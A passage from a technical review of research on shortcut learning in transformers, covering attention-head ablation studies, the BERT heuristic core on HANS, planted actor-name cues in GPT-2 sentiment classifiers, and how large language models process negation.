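CoRelNet did much better on row patterns, where the transformer was at chance. It did much worse when it had to compare colour and shape separately, perhaps because a single similarity score for each pair cannot easily distinguish the two. In a related set of tasks, Kerg and colleagues gave the classifier the objects' content as well as their similarities, and its average performance on new objects fell. With access to content, a classifier can evidently rely on features of the training objects that don't carry over to new ones.

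How the network measured similarity also mattered. CoRelNet uses the same vector for both sides of each comparison, so identical objects get high scores from the start. Kerg and colleagues also tried separate learned matrices for the two sides, like the query and key matrices in a transformer. The separate matrices could have learned the same similarity measure but did not, and accuracy on new objects fell.

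In the test closest to a shortcut test, each object had a background colour added as a distractor, which the encoder had to learn to ignore. CoRelNet and a similar network had trouble doing so, and often needed a strong penalty on the encoder's output to do well. Separating relations from content did not reliably stop the colour from affecting the answer, because it had already influenced the similarity scores.

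These experiments don't show whether the same change would help with text. A classifier that sees only similarities could not use the word "not" itself as a label cue, but it also could not tell "not good" from "so good" unless the similarities happened to differ in a useful way. It might instead learn to use word overlap as a shortcut, since similarity scores between two sentences measure that overlap directly.

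### Whether one attention function suits every task

In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (July 2026), Teney, Jiang and colleagues kept the overall structure of a GPT-style transformer but replaced two of its functions, the softmax in attention and the GeLU non-linearity in the feed-forward layers, with curves whose shapes are learned. In place of the usual $\exp(q\cdot k/\sqrt{d})$, their attention layer uses $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a learned curve applied to each entry of the query and key.

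They first learned the curves for a dataset, using examples held out from training the other weights. Then they froze the curves and trained new models from scratch in the usual way, with the same settings as the standard transformer, so any improvement had to come from the changed functions.

The improvements were large on simple algorithmic tasks. Models learned four-digit addition two to three times faster, for example, and results varied less between runs on several tasks. But models using curves learned for one task often did worse on another than the standard transformer. The improvements on natural language and computer code were small but carried over much better between datasets. Teney and colleagues conclude that the standard transformer is rarely the best design even among close alternatives, but that more specialised designs sacrifice generality.

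The study did not measure reliance on cue words or overlap. Its closest test was a copying task, in which models trained on sequences of 2 to 10 tokens had to copy sequences of 16 to 20. The standard transformer failed completely at these unseen lengths. A version that lowers attention scores with distance did somewhat better, and learned curves improved it further. However, the researchers had chosen those curves using sequences of up to 15 tokens, so the curves contained information about sequences longer than those in the training data. The study's main design also changed attention and the feed-forward layers together, so it is hard to know how much of an improvement came from attention.

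### Shortcut bias in networks without attention

Networks without attention can also rely on a shortcut more than the data justify. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. For example, a large patch of background colour in a photograph may be more available than the shape of a small bird.

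The study used synthetic data with a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was usually less predictive. Multiplying the shortcut's values made it more available. The study measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than the best possible classifier would, because some reliance on an imperfect cue can be statistically justified.

Linear networks relied on the shortcut about as much as they should. Adding a single hidden layer with a common non-linear function made networks rely on it too much, and deeper networks had a stronger bias. When the shortcut was available enough, networks preferred it even though the core feature was more predictive.

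Hermann and colleagues also derived a condition for this preference in a simplified, very wide network with one hidden layer. The hidden layer uses ReLU, a function that outputs positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If $a$ is the amount by which a feature is amplified and $\mu$ measures how well it separates the two labels, the network relies more on the shortcut when

$$a_{\text{shortcut}}\;\mu_{\text{shortcut}}>a_{\text{core}}\;\mu_{\text{core}}$$

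A feature that predicts the label 90% of the time has a $\mu$ of about 1.28, and one that predicts it 85% of the time has a $\mu$ of about 1.04. The network therefore relies more on the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's. In a linear network, changing the amplification does not make the network more sensitive to one feature than the other. The derivation uses several approximations, but the direction of bias it predicts matches the experiments.

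Every standard transformer layer contains a feed-forward network with a hidden layer of this general kind, so a transformer could have this bias whatever its attention does. Attention could still strengthen the bias by changing the availability of features. In the earlier example of a 20-token text, the head that favours "not" passes on nearly 18 times as much of that word's value as equal weights would, so the feed-forward network would receive a much stronger signal from the word. This link is only a hypothesis, because Hermann and colleagues did not study attention.

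The non-linear function can also change which feature a network learns. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained fully connected networks on images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of an object, both of which predicted the label. Networks with ReLU relied entirely on the digit. When only the photograph was informative, their accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

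The researchers then learned two new functions to replace ReLU, one to favour the digit and one to favour the photograph. Networks trained from scratch with the second function relied more on the photograph, although their training images and the rest of their design had not changed. The researchers had chosen this function using examples in which only the photograph was useful, so, as with the copying task, it carried some information about the desired answer. The experiment still shows that a small change unrelated to attention can shift a network's reliance from one feature to another.

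Teney and colleagues found that this preference changed during training, and that with enough steps the networks came to rely mainly on the simpler feature, the digit. Longer training had the opposite effect on Murty and colleagues' transformers, which moved from the linear rule to the hierarchical one.

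## Attention heads that carry shortcuts in text classifiers

Besides comparing whole networks across architectures, researchers can search a single trained model for the attention heads through which a cue affects the answer. They can start with the attention weights. If a head gives most of its weight to "nobody", this suggests that the head relies on that word, but does not prove that the word caused the prediction.

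### High weights with small effects

A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so a token with a large weight adds little if its value vector is very short. For example, a token with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2 contributes 0.4, five times as much. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives a lot of attention to special tokens, such as the one that separates two sentences. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) accounted for both weight and vector length and found that these tokens contribute little.

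Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to put its weight somewhere. Large language models often put it on the first token of the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that this token's values are much smaller than those of other tokens. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that attending to the first token helps a model avoid mixing its tokens' vectors too much.

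The same pattern of attention weights can matter in one model and not in another. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in several models that process images and text, a few image tokens received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed 3% to 16% of the output's magnitude. In Gemma-4, similar tokens had values of ordinary size, and the model depended on them.

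A token can also strongly influence a model's output while receiving little attention. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on a number theory problem. The model's most influential input received less than 1% of the attention weight in the head examined, while one of the two most attended inputs was not among the ten most influential.

### Weights that encode the answer

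Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, found a further problem: the attention weights themselves can carry the label. They trained a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Its attention layer computed the query from the whole review but could attend only to the first five words and to four tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", which were added to every review. The presence of these tokens therefore revealed nothing about sentiment, so a layer that picked out informative words would have given them little weight.

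The table shows how much they got. One version of the classifier added up the attention-weighted vectors, and the other passed them through a recurrent convolutional network (RCNN), which can use their positions.

| After attention | Review | Weight on "A" | Weight on "B", "C" and "D" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Positive | 68.0% | 0.3% | 68.3% |
| Sum | Negative | 0.1% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
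| RCNN | Positive | 16.1% | 0.9% | 17.0% |
| RCNN | Negative | 1.3% | 83.9% | 85.2% |

In three of the four cases, the added tokens received more than half the attention weight. The classifier had determined the sentiment when it computed the query, and it then encoded the result by attending to "A" for positive and the others for negative. A map of these weights would make the letter "A" look like the reason for a positive classification.

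This classifier had one attention layer over fixed word vectors and was not a transformer. That layer had only five opening words to attend to besides the added tokens. Bai and colleagues could largely prevent the attention weights from encoding the label. They first trained the rest of the network with random attention weights, which cannot encode a label, and only then trained the attention layer. The added tokens' share of attention fell to between 2.6% and 20.6%.

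Researchers have debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions since 2019, when Jain and Wallace showed that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the learned weights can still be relevant even if other weights would work. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the dispute and conclude that weight maps are useful for forming hypotheses, but that testing those hypotheses requires interventions, in which researchers change something in the model or its input and record the effect on the output. In Bai and colleagues' classifier, for example, replacing a telling word late in a review could change the prediction even though that word had zero attention weight.

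### Ablation, patching and pruning

The simplest intervention on a head is ablation, which switches it off. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. This can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, so any errors may come from that state rather than from the loss of the head. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a dataset instead, which reduces this problem. Patching substitutes the output that the head produced for a different input, such as the same sentence with one name changed. Pruning removes many parts at once to test what the remaining ones can do.

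Ablation can make a head look less important than it is, because other parts of the model may compensate for its removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that switching off one attention layer of a language model could cause another layer to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found partial compensation for many individual heads in later layers. A head can also have several functions, in which case ablation shows that the head matters but not which function was needed.

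### Attention from negated words to "not"

Zhao and Bethard (2020), in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, tested whether attention heads directly connect "not" with the words in its scope. They treated each head as a classifier that marks a word as negated if it attends most to the negating word. In a perfect head, the word "laugh" in "The critic did not laugh" would attend most to "not".

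They scored each head with F1, which combines precision (the share of marked words that really are in the scope) and recall (the share of words in the scope that the head marks). The average head in BERT-base scored 9.0, and the best scored 53.8. Whether a word was in the scope explained far more of that head's attention to the negating word than distance did. The same head scored highest on two quite different collections, Sherlock Holmes stories and reviews.

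The head's score of 53.8 is only 3.1 points above the 50.7 from marking every word as negated, although its precision was much higher (76.2% compared with 34.0%). The best heads in the other three models, BERT-large and two sizes of RoBERTa, scored between 31.1 and 41.0, below that baseline but above the 20.4 from the best rule based on a fixed distance.

Zhao and Bethard then fine-tuned the models to label the words in each negation's scope. Fine-tuning changes attention whatever the task, so they also created a control task with the same sentences and two labels. In the control task, each word had a fixed, arbitrary label, so a model could succeed by memorising words without learning anything about negation. If fine-tuning strengthens heads that track scope, those heads' scores should rise more after the negation task than after the control task.

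| Model | Average head before fine-tuning | After control task | After negation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 9.0 | 9.0 | 11.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12.1 | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| BERT-large | 5.9 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 9.4 | 11.5 | 13.2 |

The score of BERT-base's best head rose from 53.8 to 67.7 after the negation task, but was 53.1 after the control task. Heads that started with high scores did not generally gain more than others.

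All four models improved on their pretrained versions after the negation task, but only the two base-size models beat their controls by a statistically significant margin. RoBERTa-large's average gain over its control was as large as RoBERTa-base's but varied more between runs, so the lack of significance may be due to noise. BERT-large showed no advantage over its control. Both large models still achieved F1 scores above 95 on the task, so they probably represent scope in some other way. Zhao and Bethard suggest that information about "not" could travel through a chain of other words, or that the value vectors could matter more than the attention weights.

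Without the control task, the rise in BERT-large's score would have looked like evidence that it had learned to attend to negation. Even for BERT-base, the evidence is limited to attention weights, because Zhao and Bethard did not switch off any heads. BERT-base hardly reacted to "not" in the fill-in-the-blank tests described earlier, so a model can contain a head that connects "not" with its scope and still ignore "not" in its answer.

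### Shallow heads that correct answers depend on

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, used pruning and ablation to study a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MultiNLI. This model had partly overcome the shortcuts that HANS tests for. It correctly classified 86.7% of the misleading pairs with swapped subjects and objects, whereas the BERT model in the original HANS tests scored 0%. The improvement on HANS came late in fine-tuning, long after accuracy on MultiNLI had levelled off.

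One explanation is that the model contains separate subnetworks, some that follow shortcuts and some that follow better rules, and that one of the better ones eventually takes over during training. Researchers had proposed this to explain grokking in small models. If it is right, the two kinds of subnetwork should use different heads, and the part of the model needed for correct answers should shrink when the better one takes over.

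To test this, Bhaskar and colleagues searched for small subnetworks that reproduce the full model's predictions. They gave each head and feed-forward layer a number that determines whether it stays, and adjusted these numbers by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed. They replaced each removed part with its mean output. They ran the search 12 times at each of two sizes, from different random starting points.

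With half of the parts removed, all 12 subnetworks stayed within three points of the full model on MultiNLI, but their results on HANS varied widely, with accuracy ranging from 4.1% to 50.2% on pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept". Their ranking also depended on the type of pair. One scored 41.4% on swapped subjects and objects and 18.0% on the "if" pairs, while another scored 19.5% and 50.2%. With 70% removed, the subnetworks still scored 74% to 76% on MultiNLI but followed the shortcuts on almost every type of misleading pair.

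However, all 24 subnetworks shared nine of BERT's 144 heads. If the searches had kept heads at random, the 12 smaller subnetworks alone would be expected to share only about 0.00008 heads (144 × 0.3¹²). The same nine heads also appeared in subnetworks taken from the model just before its HANS accuracy began to rise. As that accuracy rose, the smallest subnetwork that could match the full model on HANS grew. Both findings contradict the idea of competing subnetworks.

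Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the heuristic core. Four attend mostly between copies of the same word in the premise and hypothesis, which is the comparison the overlap cue requires. Others attend to the previous or next token, and the ones in higher layers often attend to the separator.

If these heads only produced shortcuts, switching them off should have improved the results on HANS. Switching off some of them did the opposite:

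| Heads switched off | MultiNLI | Subject and object swapped | Prepositional phrase | Clause after "if" | Clause after a verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.0% | 33.4% |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 73.1% | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% | 21.2% | 12.7% |
| That head and two others, in layers 2 and 3 | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 20.1% | 4.7% |
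| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0% | 88.3% | 76.5% | 37.6% | 34.1% |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 72.2% | 41.1% | 38.7% |

A single head in layer 4 accounted for 41 points of the score on pairs with swapped subjects and objects, but less than half a point on MultiNLI. Removing three early heads together lowered the score on the swapped pairs by 83 points, somewhat more than the 76-point total from removing each one separately.

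Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that heads outside the core use what the core computes. To reject "The president advised the doctor" as a consequence of "The doctor advised the president", a model has to find "doctor" in both sentences and detect that its role has changed. An early head that matches the two copies performs a shallow operation, which on its own suggests entailment. But a later head needs that match to compare the roles, so without the early head the model loses the correct rule.

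Even with three of these early heads switched off by replacing their outputs with their means, the model accepted over 96% of the swapped hypotheses as entailed, as the overlap rule predicts. This result fits less well with the idea that these heads are the source of the shortcut. Other parts of the model can apparently produce the same answer. The mean outputs may also have still carried some information about overlap.

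By contrast, removing either of the two late heads in the table improved results on "if" clauses, by 4.6 and 8.1 points, but lowered the MultiNLI score by about two points. Some of the core therefore seems to worsen the model's performance, at least on certain pairs.

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrased questions, a task that also rewards word overlap. Five of its eight core heads were the same as in the MultiNLI model, and the head in layer 4 again had the largest effect. This suggests that BERT may have learned to match repeated words in pretraining, though they did not test that. RoBERTa had a similar core of 11 heads, with smaller effects. In GPT-2, removing some core heads raised accuracy on the "if" pairs by up to 10 points, while removing others lowered it by 13.

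Bhaskar and colleagues say their results suggest that switching off heuristic components cannot make a model more robust. This conclusion is best supported for whole heads. *A Win-win Deal* (2022) looked for subnetworks that are both small and robust, and some of those it found in a fine-tuned BERT scored nearly 100% on HANS. *Debiasing Masks* (2022) reduced reliance on shortcuts by removing selected weights from a network. A single head could contain both weights used for a shortcut and weights used for the correct rule.

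### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, studied a single-word cue they had planted. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify short extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. In a small part of the training data, they replaced the actor's name so that one actor, such as Morgan Freeman, appeared only in positive reviews and another, such as Adam Sandler, only in negative ones. They chose the names arbitrarily. In the test reviews, they compared the original name with each planted name.

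With the planted names in 0.3% of the training reviews, the average results over four models were:

| Test reviews | "Positive" actor | Original actor | "Negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the models misclassified nearly every review with a misleading name. Names that matched the label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by about four points when they appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews.

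Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find the components responsible. This method replaces a component's output along chosen connections only. They ran a model on a review with the planted name and on the same review with a neutral name, then copied outputs from the second run into the first. A few heads in the last layers had the largest direct effects, especially one in the final layer. These "label heads" gave planted names more weight than neutral ones, and their output moved the prediction towards the label paired with the name.

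Most of what the label heads passed on came from feed-forward layers at the position of the name, especially the first, and the heads did not store the association themselves. This fits the earlier experiments on training, in which feed-forward layers stored simple associations. When Eshuijs and colleagues copied only this route from a run with the "negative" actor into a run with a neutral name, it reproduced 57% of the actor's effect on positive reviews and 69% of the effect on negative ones, so the rest must have come through other routes.

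Eshuijs and colleagues describe the model as choosing a label before it has processed the whole text. The label heads are near the end of the network and can attend to the full review. But the label information they take from the vector at the actor's name cannot depend on what the review says after the name, because GPT-2's causal mask prevents that vector from containing anything about later words.

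They turned this finding into a method for detecting shortcuts, called Head-based Token Attribution. It selects the heads whose output strongly favours one label, then gives each token *i* the score

$$\mathrm{HTA}_i=\sum_{\text{selected heads}}\alpha_{Ti}\;\mathrm{LD}(v_i)$$

Here $\alpha_{Ti}$ is the attention weight from the last token to token *i*, and $\mathrm{LD}(v_i)$ is how much token *i*'s value, after multiplication by the head's output matrix, raises one label's logit relative to the other's. A token with a weight of 0.5 and a logit difference of 0.02 scores 0.01, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a difference of 2 scores 0.4. The method thus avoids the main weakness of weight maps, which would rank the first token higher despite its smaller effect on the logits.

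The method separated planted names from neutral ones about as well as LIME, an established method, with a wider gap between the two groups' scores. It needs only one pass through the model, while LIME alters the input many times. However, it locates where label information is, which may not be where the information came from. If a model read a sentence properly and collected the result at the full stop, the method would highlight the full stop.

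Switching off the label heads reduced the average accuracy drop caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with the original names changed by less than one point, so the heads contributed little else to the task. After the ablation, the "negative" actor lowered accuracy on positive reviews by only 0.8 points, but the "positive" actor still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11.3. Eshuijs and colleagues note that later heads can compensate for ablated ones, which might account for some of the remaining effect.

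GPT-2 predicts the label at the last token, so some attention heads had to carry the cue to that token. Identifying those heads does not show that attention made the model rely on the cue. The names became cues because of how the researchers had arranged the training data.

### Why some shortcut heads can be removed

In BERT, heads that detect word overlap support the correct rule, and removing them makes the model worse, whereas removing the heads that carry an actor's name in GPT-2 does almost no harm. The cues themselves probably explain much of this difference. An actor's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, and the other words are usually enough to tell. Word overlap is misleading as a rule for entailment, but a model still has to match words across the two sentences to work out whether one follows from the other.

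The position of the heads may also matter. BERT's most important core heads are in layers 2 to 4, where many later heads can use their output, while GPT-2's label heads are in the last layers and act directly on the prediction. Removing the two late heads in BERT's core improved some results, which fits this explanation.

The models also differ, and Bhaskar and colleagues' mixed results for GPT-2 suggest that this could matter. The way the researchers chose heads could matter too. Bhaskar and colleagues selected heads that the model needs to reproduce its ordinary predictions, so it is less surprising that removing them does harm. Eshuijs and colleagues selected heads that strongly favour a label in a model with a planted cue. They also found that the cue involved fewer components when it was more frequent in training, so a rarer or less regular cue might be harder to remove cleanly. Studying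 both kinds of cue in the same model would be the most direct way to separate these explanations, but neither group did this.

The stage of training could also matter. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained very small transformers to classify the sum of five numbers as odd or even. In 90% of the training examples, a simpler cue, such as whether the first number was odd, matched the correct answer. They tested the models on examples where the cue was always wrong. Switching off attention raised accuracy by 42 points in a one-layer model that followed the cue. In a two-layer model that had learned the sum, it lowered accuracy by 28 points, with large variation between runs.

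The 42-point gain may have come from damaging the one-layer model rather than from uncovering a better rule. A model that always follows a misleading cue scores close to 0%, so damage that reduces it to guessing would raise its score to about 50%. The GPT-2 result is more convincing because accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed the same.

The word "not" resembles both kinds of cue, so removing every head that carries information about it would be a poor fix. Removing a head that counteracts the negation might help, and *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that generative models contain attention modules of this kind.

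## How attention handles "not" inside large language models

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhejian Zhou and colleagues looked for attention that applies "not" and attention that works against it. They studied base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions, so any errors these models make with "not" can't come from fine-tuning on a skewed dataset.

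### Right direction, wrong answer

The study used 162 questions, each in four wordings, for 648 pairs of prompts. One negated prompt is "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and its positive version replaces "not" with "indeed". Each pair has two candidate answers, such as "dog" for the negated prompt and "frog" for the positive one. A model is correct if it gives the right candidate a higher logit than the other, so guessing would score 50%.

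Six open-weight models with about 7 billion learned weights each scored 92% to 97% on the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% on the negated ones. That looks like guessing. To check, Zhou and colleagues measured how far each model preferred "dog" to "frog":

$$\Delta(P)=\ell_P(\text{dog})-\ell_P(\text{frog})$$

Here $\ell_P$ is the logit that the model gives a word after prompt $P$. Their measure of sensitivity to negation is the share of pairs in which $\Delta$ is higher for the negated prompt than for the positive one. Suppose a model gives "frog" a logit of 5 and "dog" a logit of 1 after the positive prompt, then 3 and 2 after the negated one. $\Delta$ rises from −4 to −1, so the preference moves in the right direction, but the model still answers "frog".

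All six models moved in the right direction on 95% to 98% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random shifts. This measure counts a shift of any size, even if the answer doesn't flip, unlike the average sensitivity of a Boolean function, which counts only flips.

Both prompts contain an extra word, so sentence length alone doesn't explain the shift. This control is useful because adding "very" had changed BERT's predictions about as much as adding a negation did. "Indeed" may make "frog" slightly more likely, which would make the models look more sensitive to negation than they are. Still, on these prompts the models seldom miss the negation altogether. More often, a stronger association with the negated word outweighs it.

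### The route from "not" to the answer

The most detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. "Not" comes before "amphibian" in the prompt, so the causal mask lets "amphibian" attend to it. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell negated prompts from positive ones, using only the vector at the last token of the negated phrase. The classifier was almost always right by layer 4. Attention must have carried the information to that token, but as with the similar tests on BERT, this does not prove that the model uses it.

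Attention also has to bring information about the negated phrase to the last token, where Llama makes its prediction. To find the layers responsible, the researchers used an ablation they call Attention Sink, which lets the last token attend only to itself and the first token. The first token marks the beginning of the text and carries no useful information. Under this restriction, an attention head can still process the last token but can't bring in information from the rest of the prompt.

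This disrupts the model less than replacing a head's output with zeros, since heads often attend to those two tokens anyway. In the unaltered models, the two tokens received 64% to 80% of the last token's attention weight, averaged over all heads and layers.

Restricting a few neighbouring layers at a time had opposite effects at different depths:

- Around layer 14, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply.
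- Around layer 17, accuracy rose.
- In much later layers, it barely changed.

When the researchers patched in attention outputs from the positive prompt, the middle layers were again important. Here they averaged the logits over several right and several wrong answers per prompt, which makes it less likely that the layers they found matter only for one word, such as "dog".

Attention around layer 14 therefore helps the model apply "not", but attention a few layers later pushes it back towards "frog". Zhou and colleagues call the heads that cause this later push shortcut attention heads. They suspect that these heads respond to words that often occur together, regardless of the words between them.

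### Restricting the late layers

If late attention causes errors, restricting all of it should help. The researchers restricted every layer from a chosen one to the end of the network, and reported the starting layer that worked best for each model:

| Model | Negated prompts, unaltered model | Late attention restricted | Restriction starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | Layer 17 of 32 |
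| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% | Layer 18 of 32 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | Layer 27 of 42 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | Layer 21 of 32 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | Layer 28 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | Layer 23 of 28 |

Accuracy on the positive prompts had almost reached its normal level by the same layers, so the restriction reduced it only slightly. But each of these prompts is a single short sentence, and a model may need attention in its late layers for longer texts.

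The gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same prompts they report results on. With only 162 distinct questions, accuracies near 50% have a standard error of up to about 4 points. Picking the best of around 30 layers could explain a good part of the 8-point gains in the two Qwen models, but it is unlikely to explain the 17-point gain in Llama or the 21-point gain in Mistral.

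Even at the best layer, Llama got 32% of the negated prompts wrong, down from 50%. Late attention therefore explains about a third of its errors. In the remaining cases, the association may already be too strong by layer 17, or the model may never have computed a suitable alternative.

The researchers also tried skipping the late layers by applying the model's output matrix to a vector from an intermediate layer, a method known as the logit lens. This gave smaller gains, and Llama reached only 53.6%. Skipping whole layers removes their feed-forward networks as well as their attention, so the gains may be smaller because the late feed-forward networks help the model reach the right answer. The intermediate vector may also be a poor fit for the output matrix.

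### Constructing "not gas" or suppressing "gas"

A model could handle "not gas" in two ways. It could promote every word that fits the subject and then push down those with the negated property, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression. Or it could build a representation of "not gas" that promotes words for solids and liquids, which they call construction. Earlier studies of attention heads had mostly found suppression.

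To see which one Llama uses, they applied the logit lens to the output of attention at the last token. This output promoted "solid" when the prompt contained "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". They then used the language model gpt-oss-120b to search the ten most promoted tokens in each of layers 10 to 18 for tokens related to the negated phrase. The search found at least one for more than 80% of the prompts. Among the tokens pushed down most, it found words related to the original concept for just over 30% of the prompts. Both kinds of evidence were most common at layer 14, where the ablation had done the most harm.

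They conclude that Llama does both, but relies more on construction. The comparison of 80% with 30% only weakly supports the claim that it relies more on construction. A prompt counts as evidence for construction if one of as many as 90 tokens is related to the negated phrase, and far more words are compatible with "not gas" than are close to "gas". The annotating model's instructions were also lenient, with a worked example suggesting that "Remaining" could be evidence of "not biodegradable". And "solid" might appear because the prompt is about states of matter, rather than because Llama represents "not gas".

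The examples from the feed-forward layers are more specific but rarer. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split these layers' outputs into many simpler components, then inspected those that most strongly promoted the right answer. For a list of operating systems that are not open source, one component promoted "Windows" and ".exe". The researchers checked roughly 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable components of this kind for eight.

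### Negated prompts during pretraining

The developers of OLMo 2 released checkpoints from its pretraining, so Zhou and colleagues could test when the errors begin. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early in training, then rose again and levelled off. The model was already sensitive to negation early on. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shortcut heads formed early and biased the model towards the associated answer. This fits the finding that transformers learn simple associations before they learn to use context. But their evidence is accuracy scores, which do not show when any particular head formed.

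The same curve could arise without any shortcut heads. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, split the task of answering a negated question into answering the original question and understanding the negation. In a simple version of this account, a model knows the original answer with probability $a$ and takes account of "not" with probability $u$. If there are two options, its accuracy on negated questions is

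$$ua+(1-u)(1-a)$$

A model that has learned no facts has $a=0.5$ and scores 50%. Once it has learned many facts but little about negation, say $a=0.9$ and $u=0.1$, it scores 18%. With $a=0.95$ and $u=0.6$, its score rises to 59%. Accuracy falls because the model gets better at the original question, and recovers when it starts to take "not" into account.

Zhang and colleagues found this pattern by comparing models of different sizes, not checkpoints. In the GPT-3 models, accuracy on the original questions rose steadily with size, while the ability to tell negated questions from ordinary ones rose abruptly after a certain point. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) similarly explain that larger models choose "dog" when asked what a beagle is not a type of because they have learned to link beagles with dogs but haven't learned to apply "not". Both accounts are compatible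 with the ablation results, since late attention could be one way the link reaches the answer.

OLMo 2 may not be typical. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight Pythia models at eight points in pretraining and found no clear pattern on negated questions. They note that McKenzie and colleagues saw accuracy on these questions start to fall during training only in the two largest Anthropic models they tested, with 13 and 52 billion weights. These tests used multiple-choice questions, which may have been so difficult for smaller models that the results would not reveal a shortcut.

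### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, by Yoon, Lim and colleagues (October 2026), gives a different account of these errors. Its benchmark has 105,048 pairs of questions or incomplete sentences, drawn from six datasets on facts, logical reasoning and images. One version in each pair is negated with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". If a model answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Spain, it should name something else when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

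The researchers counted only cases where the model had answered the original question correctly. On average, the eight models repeated that answer 37% to 71% of the time:

| Model | Repeated the original answer |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3-27B-IT | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 71.1% |

When the models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. They repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it, and when it was the answer they usually gave to negated questions of the same type. For example, a model that tends to answer "Paris" when asked for a city that is not a given country's capital will often be right, but it will be wrong when the country is France.

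Some of the repetition may be a reasonable response to a strange question. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, and a person might assume that "not" was a slip and answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and clear, but deliberately kept unnatural ones. The percentages are therefore better evidence of how models answer these questions than of how often they misread "not" in ordinary text.

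### How Gemma gets from Madrid to Paris

To find out how models succeed, the researchers examined cases where Gemma 3-12B-IT, an instruction-trained model from Google, changed its answer appropriately when "not" was added to a question. They replaced parts of the model's computation with the corresponding parts from the original question and measured how much of the effect of "not" this undid. For example, suppose "not" turns a 6-point preference for "Madrid" into a 4-point preference for "Paris", a change of 10 points. A replacement that reduces the preference for "Paris" to 2 points has undone 20% of the effect.

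Replacing what attention carried directly from "not" to the last token undid only 1.3%. The indirect route, through words such as "the capital of", mattered much more. Replacing what attention carried from "not" to those words in layers 8 to 11 undid 15.1%, and replacing what it carried from them to the last token in layers 22 to 25 undid 21.9%. A single-word cue could take the direct route, but in these successful cases Gemma mostly combined "not" with other words first, as it would have to do to apply the negation.

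At the last token, "not" changes the vector in a similar direction whatever the question is about, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the mean direction in layer 22. Subtracting this mean direction restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, but worked less well in other models. In Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, the subtraction had the greatest effect at layer 13. Zhou and colleagues, using different prompts and methods, found that their ablation did the most harm at nearly the same depth in the base version of the model.

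After this point, Yoon and colleagues identify three changes in Gemma:

- Some attention heads attend less to the word that leads to the original answer. One head in layer 31 reduced its weight on words such as "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6%.
- Other heads attend more to the words that specify the kind of answer, which supports cities in general.
- Some units in the feed-forward layers, called neurons, favour particular cities.

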